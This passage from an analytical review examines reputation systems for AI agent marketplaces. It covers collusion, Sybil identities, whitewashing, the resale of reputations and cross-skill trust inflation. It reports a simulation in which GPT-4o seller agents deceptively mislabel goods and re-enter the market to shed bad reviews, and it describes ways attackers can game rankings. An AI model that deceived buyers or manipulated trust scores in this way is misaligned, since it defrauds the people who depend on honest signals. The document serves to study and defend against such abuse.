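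Fees are another obstacle. Admitting a payment over a single link costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, while the median payment in Anduin's data was one cent. Unless AgentValve ran on a cheaper blockchain, it would be better suited to larger purchases.

### AgentRank-UC: combining popularity and performance

AgentRank-UC, a ranking system from *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025), relies on reports instead of payments. Agents report how often they called other agents and how well those agents performed. One score follows the calls, much as PageRank follows links between web pages, and another gives more weight to calls that were successful, fast, cheap and safe. The system combines them as

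rank ∝ usage^p × competence^(1 − p)

where p sets the importance of usage. An agent that is popular but performs badly therefore gets a lower rank than its popularity alone would give it.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh simulated a market in which a clique of five to ten agents kept calling each other to inflate their usage. Across three kinds of task, the clique received 14% to 17% of all rank when ranking was based only on usage, 8% to 9% when it was based only on competence, and 11% to 12% under AgentRank-UC, which combines the two. The paper's other experiments suggest that the market had 100 agents, in which case an equal share for the clique would have been 5% to 10%. AgentRank-UC therefore reduced the benefit of collusion compared with ranking by usage alone, but may not have removed it.

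The colluders in this simulation also did not lie about each other's performance, which would be the most obvious lie to tell. They called each other often, but the simulation recorded the true outcomes of those calls. In a real market, each could report that the others had performed perfectly, which would inflate their apparent competence as well. The paper proposes random audits and less influence for new identities, but its experiment tested only the ranking formula.

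The paper's proof that collusion can't capture the entire ranking likewise assumes that the clique doesn't change its competence scores. It also assumes a fixed number of agents, which leaves out the main advantage of Sybil identities.

### What honest newcomers have to pay

A barrier to new Sybil identities is usually a barrier to honest newcomers as well, and the four systems place it in different spots:

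| System | What a new seller needs | What a new buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | Trust from a peer whose own trust traces back to a pre-trusted one | Nothing, because everyone shares the same scores |
| Anduin | A customer who also buys from other sellers' customers' providers | A first purchase made without a rating |
| AgentValve | A fee equal to the capacity it wants, or links earned in other ways | A first purchase from a seller with starting capacity |
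| AgentRank-UC | Nothing, because every agent gets a starting share of rank | Nothing, because everyone shares the same ranking |

AgentValve has the most explicit price. It depends on a set of honest agents called TrustRoots, similar in role to EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. A new seller can pay a fee for a link from a TrustRoot, and the link's capacity equals the fee. A $10 fee lets the seller receive up to $10 at a time from buyers who rely on that link. Splitting the $10 among many Sybil identities doesn't increase an operator's total capacity.

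The fee is non-refundable, unlike collateral, which a seller can get back if it behaves. Suppose an honest translator pays a $10 fee and makes a profit of $3 on each $10 job. It needs four jobs to recover the fee. A cheat that takes $10 from its first buyer and delivers nothing breaks even if that buyer complains, and profits from a second victim if the first buyer doesn't. The fee therefore deters fraud only when buyers notice and report it.

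Anduin charges no fee, but a new translator has no rating until a suitable customer finds it some other way. The translator could also buy visibility as an attacker would, by creating buyers that pay popular providers and then pay the translator. Anduin treats both cases the same way, so an honest seller would pay as much as an attacker for the same visibility. A dishonest seller that expects to make more from each customer can afford to pay more.

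AgentRank-UC favors newcomers the most, and therefore Sybil identities too. If every agent gets an equal share of the starting usage, an operator that adds 900 fake identities to a market of 100 honest agents receives 90% of it. The operator keeps that 90% if the fake identities and the honest agents each call only members of their own group. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a larger starting share. This would reduce the operator's advantage, but it would also put the honest translator without credentials back near the bottom of the list.

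## Leaving a bad record behind and misusing a good one

The dishonest translation seller can raise its Beta score from 0.25 to the newcomer's 0.50 by returning under a new identity, which is called whitewashing. A market could remove this incentive by trusting newcomers no more than known cheats, but that would harm honest newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows how much of this harm is unavoidable.

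In one reported case from online support groups in the 1990s, a woman invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend, and when her group found out, she took new stories to other groups. In another, someone deceived a group for parents of premature babies, and members then agreed to give a coordinator information to prove that they really were parents. The suspicion put some newcomers off.

### Why honest newcomers pay dues

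In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large population meets in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and its partner loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each round, newcomers permanently replace a share α of the players, so if α is 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average. Everyone can see the full and accurate history of every name, but players can take a new name at any time for free.

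Permanent names would make cooperation easy to sustain. Players could cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, and a cheater would gain 1 now but lose 2 in the next round. When players can change names freely, a cheater avoids this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

Taking a new name would not help an offender if everybody stopped cooperating after the first offence, but that rule is as fragile here as it is in Nowak and Sigmund's model.

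Friedman and Resnick propose a convention they call "paying your dues". When an established player with a clean record meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. The newcomer's losses have to be just large enough to make switching to a new name unattractive.

Suppose players collect dues in a share q of the rounds. A player that cheats now gains 1, and with probability 1 − α it is still in the game next round under its new name. If players are collecting dues in that round, the new name costs it 2 when it meets an established player. It costs 1 when it meets another newcomer, because the player misses the chance to collect dues itself. If the population is large and mistakes are rare, the expected cost of cheating is

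(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = (1 − α)(2 − α)q

Cheating stops being profitable when this reaches 1, so

q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

With α at 0.1, players need to collect dues in about 58% of rounds. An honest newcomer's expected payoff in its first round then falls from 1 to about −0.05. It gets some of this back later by collecting dues from others, but not all, because each payment costs the newcomer 2 and gives the established player only 1. The average payoff per round for the whole population is

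1 − α / (2 − α)

which is about 0.95 when α is 0.1 and 0.89 when α is 0.2. Markets with a high turnover therefore lose more.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable convention does noticeably better than distrusting all newcomers (for α below 0.3). Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would be fairer, but in a large market somebody cheats by accident in almost every round.

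Dues take many forms in practice. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and when strangers trade cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation sends their card first. A new translation agent could offer its first customers a discount. In the model, a discount is more efficient than starting with small jobs, because it benefits the customer, while a small job limits what both sides can gain.

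The history in this model is always accurate, so newcomers pay dues even when nobody lies about anyone else. Slander would add to this burden, because an honest agent with a falsely ruined record might also do best to change its name, and would then have to pay its dues again.

### Charging for a name

A market can instead collect newcomers' dues as an entry fee. Members can trust newcomers as soon as they pay it, because a cheat would have to pay again for its next name. If the market shares the fees among its members, the money isn't lost. But members who leave early wouldn't get their fee back, and others might stay just to collect payments.

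If the market keeps the fees or gives them away, a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can keep poor players out. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, so a fee must exceed 100 to outweigh a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating. A poor player that stays for ten rounds can expect to gain at most 10, so it won't join at that fee. If the fee is low enough for the poor player to accept, the rich player can cheat, pay for a new name and cheat again.

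The same problem arises if some players earn more per deal than others. A $5 fee might keep out a translator who wants to do one small job, but it wouldn't stop an operator that makes $10 from each fraud.

### One permanent name per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier", a name that a person can get only once for a given set of activities. An intermediary checks who the applicants are but never learns which names they use. The method relies on a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, which works like an envelope lined with carbon paper:

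1. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
3. The applicant takes out the letter and uses it to prove that the new name is their only one of this kind.

People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust them, so honest players would choose permanent ones. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without anyone paying dues.

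The scheme has several weaknesses. If a new name appears just after somebody applied, the intermediary can guess whose it is, unless applicants wait a random time before using their names. A cheat can borrow other people's real identities to get more names. Competing intermediaries would have to share their lists of applicants, so there would probably be only one intermediary. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the job and auditing the winner.

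The designer must also decide how many activities one name should cover. If a name covers only one market, a cheat can start again in another. If it covers everything, others can link unrelated parts of a person's life, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys.

For AI agents, the person behind the name would have to be the operator. Either an operator with fifty honest agents would then have to put them all under one record, or the market would have to let operators hold several names. As with certification, honest sellers without accepted documents would be at a disadvantage.

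### Buying a good record

An operator with a bad record could also buy an identity with a good one. ERC-8004 makes this simple because each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. In the draft by De Rossi and colleagues, the registry stores ratings under the agent's number, so the ratings stay with the token after a sale.

Suppose an honest translator with 80 good reports and 20 bad ones retires and sells its identity to a cheat. The identity's Beta score starts at 0.79 and falls to 0.50, the score of a newcomer, after 60 customers complain. At $10 a job, the cheat could take $600 before a new identity would have a higher score.

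*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that the version of ERC-8004 in use clears the agent's payment address after a transfer. The new owner has to set its own address, but the ratings remain. The blockchain records transfers, so a careful buying agent could ignore ratings from before the latest transfer. This wouldn't help if the seller handed over the secret key to its wallet instead of transferring the token, since the token would stay at the same address.

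Transfers alone don't show that people are trading reputations, since platforms such as Nookplot also use them to hand out new identities. The study doesn't measure how many transfers were sales of an established record.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would give each agent a main identity that can't be transferred, because the buyer of an identity "inherits trust they did not earn". An agent could link its ERC-8004 identities on several blockchains to this main identity. Penalties would stay with the main identity even if the agent later removed the link to the blockchain where it misbehaved. But an operator could still sell the key that controls the main identity, or open a new wallet and register another main identity.

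A ban on transfers also hinders an honest company that buys a translation business and wants to keep its agents running. The chance to sell a name can encourage good conduct, too. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which players who are about to leave keep cooperating because they can privately sell their names. In an earlier model by Tadelis, names pass from more skilled players to less skilled ones, which makes reputations less informative but not useless.

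### What sellers said they would do

A seller that is about to leave and can't sell its name has little reason to protect its record. Research cited in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that negative feedback on eBay rose by 44% before sellers left. The paper uses a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, to test whether language-model agents would exploit this and other weaknesses of ratings.

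Each condition had five runs, each with ten sellers, ten buyers and ten rounds. Every agent used GPT-4o. Sellers could make high-quality or low-quality products and advertise either as the other. The market fixed the prices, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

| What the seller makes and advertises | Cost | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised honestly | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
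| Low quality, advertised honestly | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

In markets where only ratings protected buyers, the researchers interviewed every seller in every round. Each question described a weakness of the rating system and gave the seller a choice between exploiting it and behaving well. The answers did not go into the sellers' memories, so the interviews could not influence later rounds.

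| Weakness | What the seller had to decide | Chose to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving at the end | Whether to sell low quality if this were the last round and its reputation were about to disappear | 100% |
| Re-entry | Whether to take a new identity after many bad reviews for fraud | 63.4% |
| No history yet | Whether to sell low quality while buyers knew nothing about it | 43.4% |
| Cheaply earned reputation | Whether to cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
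| Delayed ratings | Whether to act dishonestly before bad ratings became visible | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that agents exploit these weaknesses without explicit instruction. The interviews are weak evidence for this because each question supplied the strategy, so a seller that answered yes may never have thought of it by itself. In the question about leaving, the researchers even told sellers that selling low quality would maximize their final profit, after making profit their sole objective in the main instructions.

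Some questions also didn't match the seller's situation. In the re-entry question, every seller read that it had many bad reviews for past fraud, even if it had been honest. The question about cutting prices offered something sellers in this market couldn't do. The least popular option was also the most bluntly worded, since the seller had to say it planned "to act dishonestly" before being caught. The differences between the percentages may therefore partly reflect the wording.

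### What the sellers did

The sellers' conduct is better evidence. Nobody ordered them to mislabel items or re-enter the market, but in an average run they listed 131.6 low-quality items as high-quality, which was 26% of everything they listed. They also re-entered the market 10.6 times per run, or in about one in ten of their turns.

Even the re-entries are hard to interpret. The instructions described the re-entry tool as a way to "refresh your brand reputation", which sounds more like a marketing campaign than a way to escape bad reviews, so some sellers may have used it without meaning to deceive anyone.

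Sellers also lost no sales by having a bad reputation. The buyers had $600 to spend each round, while all the products together could cost at most $270 if honestly labeled as low quality, and the buyers bought everything on offer. With a budget of $18 per round, a seller could make nine fakes and earn $54, or make four genuine high-quality items and earn $16. An agent that cared only about profit and understood the market would have sold only fakes from the first round and had no need for a new name.

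The sellers were therefore much more honest than their incentives gave them reason to be, perhaps because their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. But since ratings didn't affect sales, the experiment can't show how well the fear of losing a good reputation deters cheating in markets where they do.

GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one might notice that everything sells and so cheat more, or its training might make it more reluctant to cheat. The experiment tested only one model, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

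### How collateral changes the calculation

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with collateral. A seller that advertised high quality could post $8, and a buyer that received something worse could challenge the claim for $1. If the challenge succeeded, the buyer received the $8.

A successful challenge turns the seller's $6 profit from a fake into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share p of the fakes, a seller expects to earn 6 − 8p from each one. This is less than the honest profit of $4 when

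p > 1/4

so buyers don't have to challenge every fake. They also have a good reason to do so, because they spend $1 to get $8.

With collateral available, sales of fakes fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Sales of genuine high-quality items rose from 216 to 365, total seller profit from $1,234 to $1,625, and the buyers' total benefit from $776 to $1,485. (The 45.8 comes from a different set of runs than the 131.6 fakes above, so cheating varied a lot even between markets that both relied on ratings alone.)

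The researchers also tested collateral after posting alarming business news in the sellers' message channel:

| News posted to sellers | Fakes sold, ratings only | Fakes sold, with collateral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

The advantage of collateral nearly disappeared when sellers read about a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that collateral protects buyers less when competition lowers profits. But the market's prices were fixed, so the news didn't change anyone's profit and the sellers can only have been reacting to the text. The results also varied so much between the five runs (standard deviations of 6.6 and 7.8) that collateral may have had a moderate effect or none.

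The news was meant to tempt sellers to cheat, but with ratings alone, they sold far fewer fakes after reading any of it. This may be because sellers could message each other in the runs with news. The paper is inconsistent about whether they could also message each other in the runs without news, so the first row isn't a reliable baseline for the others.

The reason collateral worked so well is also unclear, because sellers didn't have to post it. Since buyers bought everything, a profit-maximizing seller would have sold its fakes without collateral and kept the full $6. The sellers may have become more honest because their new instructions spelled out the penalties for misleading claims. If buyers refused to pay high-quality prices without collateral, the penalty itself would deter more cheating.

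### Why collateral works on a seller that plans to disappear

A bad rating punishes a seller by reducing its future sales under that name, so a seller about to change its name or leave the market has nothing to lose from one. Collateral is money the seller has already handed over. A cheat that abandons its name still loses the $8 it posted, and its next identity has to post another $8 before it can make the same claim.

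This makes collateral as effective in the last round as in the first. It also suits honest newcomers better than an entry fee because they get the money back, though they still need to have it upfront. If a seller in TruthMarketTwin had to post collateral out of its $18 budget, it could make and back only one high-quality item per round instead of making four. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they need to state more precisely how the simulation accounts for this money.

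Collateral works only if someone can judge whether a claim was true. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees for this reason, since a fee requires no authority to judge anyone's conduct. In TruthMarketTwin, the program had access to the true quality of every product and made no mistakes. A translation is harder to judge, and a dishonest customer could falsely complain about good work to collect the seller's collateral.

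A short calculation shows how accurate the judge has to be. Suppose cheating sellers lose their collateral E with probability p, and honest sellers lose it by mistake with probability f. With the profits above, honesty pays better when 4 − fE > 6 − pE, or

p − f > 2/E

With $8 of collateral, the judge has to penalize cheats at least 25 percentage points more often than honest sellers. If it can't tell them apart, it penalizes both equally often, and cheating always earns $2 more, however large the collateral. Raising the collateral to $40 reduces the required difference to 5 points, but then an honest seller that loses its collateral in one deal out of ten makes no profit.

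### Earning trust on an easy task

A seller can also misuse a good record without changing its name, by earning the record on one kind of work and using it to get another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies this problem in systems that assign tasks to agents. An agent that is good at taking notes may be bad at handling payments, so it makes sense to score each agent's skills separately. But most agents will have little or no history in some skills. To fill these gaps, a system can borrow evidence from related skills and give it less weight.

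Suppose the system needs a score for phone tasks and borrows from note-taking with weight β. The score is

(phone successes + β × note successes) / (phone attempts + β × note attempts)

Now consider an agent that has never tried a phone task but has completed B note-taking tasks without a failure. Its score is

(0 + βB) / (0 + βB) = 1

Both β and B cancel, so the agent gets a perfect score for phone tasks after one successful note, even if β is tiny. An honest agent that succeeded at 22 of 24 tasks in each skill scores 0.92, so the system sends the next phone task to the first agent, which has never done one.

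The formula reduces the weight of borrowed evidence only relative to direct evidence, so when there is no direct evidence, the borrowed evidence decides the whole score. The starting counts of the Beta score would help, because borrowed evidence would no longer be the only input. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to every phone score, and β at 0.1, a single successful note would give the newcomer 0.52. The newcomer would need 69 successful notes in total to overtake the honest agent. Xia and Wang didn't test this fix, and it would only slow down an attacker that can do easy tasks automatically.

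### How much damage the attack did

Xia and Wang tested the attack on published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps and a program checks whether they succeeded. The data covered 14 agents on 168 tasks across seven skills. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

In this pool, different agents were best at phone tasks, payments and music, but choosing the best agent for each skill instead of the best agent overall raised the average score only from 0.743 to 0.784. Most agents were good at similar things, and each had about 24 attempts per skill, so there was little need to borrow evidence. Borrowing helps more when records are short. In a separate simulation with one attempt per skill, it reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent by 40%.

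The researchers then added an invented agent that had a perfect record in note-taking and no competence at phone tasks. With β at 0.1, the system gave it the phone tasks. The loss, which is the gap in true competence between the best available agent and the chosen one, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was as large when the agent's record contained one easy success as when it contained 24.

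The attack also distorted a test of whether separate scores for each skill were worthwhile. Without the attacker, separate scores improved results by 0.19 for this pair of skills. With the attacker's record included, they appeared to make results worse by 0.06, so a designer might have abandoned a useful system.

Every success on the attacker's record was genuine, so signatures and proof that the work took place wouldn't expose the attack. It also combines well with whitewashing. An agent that has failed at phone tasks can return under a new identity, complete an easy note-taking task and get a perfect phone score.

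### Which defenses worked

Most of the defenses that Xia and Wang examined failed:

- **Limiting the number of easy tasks that count** doesn't help, because one is enough.
- **Capping the borrowed evidence** did not reduce the damage in their test.
- **Borrowing only between skills that go together in the data** failed because note-taking and phone skills really did go together among the honest agents, with a correlation of 0.86.
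- **Flagging agents with perfect easy records and no direct evidence** identified every attacker without false alarms, but the system kept choosing them because a flag alone changed nothing.

The defense that worked was to borrow nothing for an agent that had never attempted the skill in question, which reduced the loss from 0.94 to 0.

An attacker can get around this rule by attempting one phone task and failing. The failure leaves it with bad direct evidence, but the system starts borrowing again. In the test, an attacker with one failure needed 64 note-taking successes to win phone tasks, which gave it a score of 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two failures, 64 successes weren't enough. The researchers didn't test larger numbers, but by the formula 128 successes would bring the score back to 0.86.

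An attacker with an accomplice might not need to fail. The accomplice could pose as a customer and set a trivial phone task, giving the attacker a genuine success in the right skill.

These results apply only to skills that a program can check. Xia and Wang exclude services such as translation, where the evidence is customers' opinions. A translation seller could build a record on short, simple texts and then use it to win legal translation work, and false reviews could inflate that record.

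Under the successful defense, even an honest agent with years of good work in related skills counts as unknown the first time it offers a new one, even though borrowing was meant to help in this situation. The agent may have to charge little for its first job to get a record.
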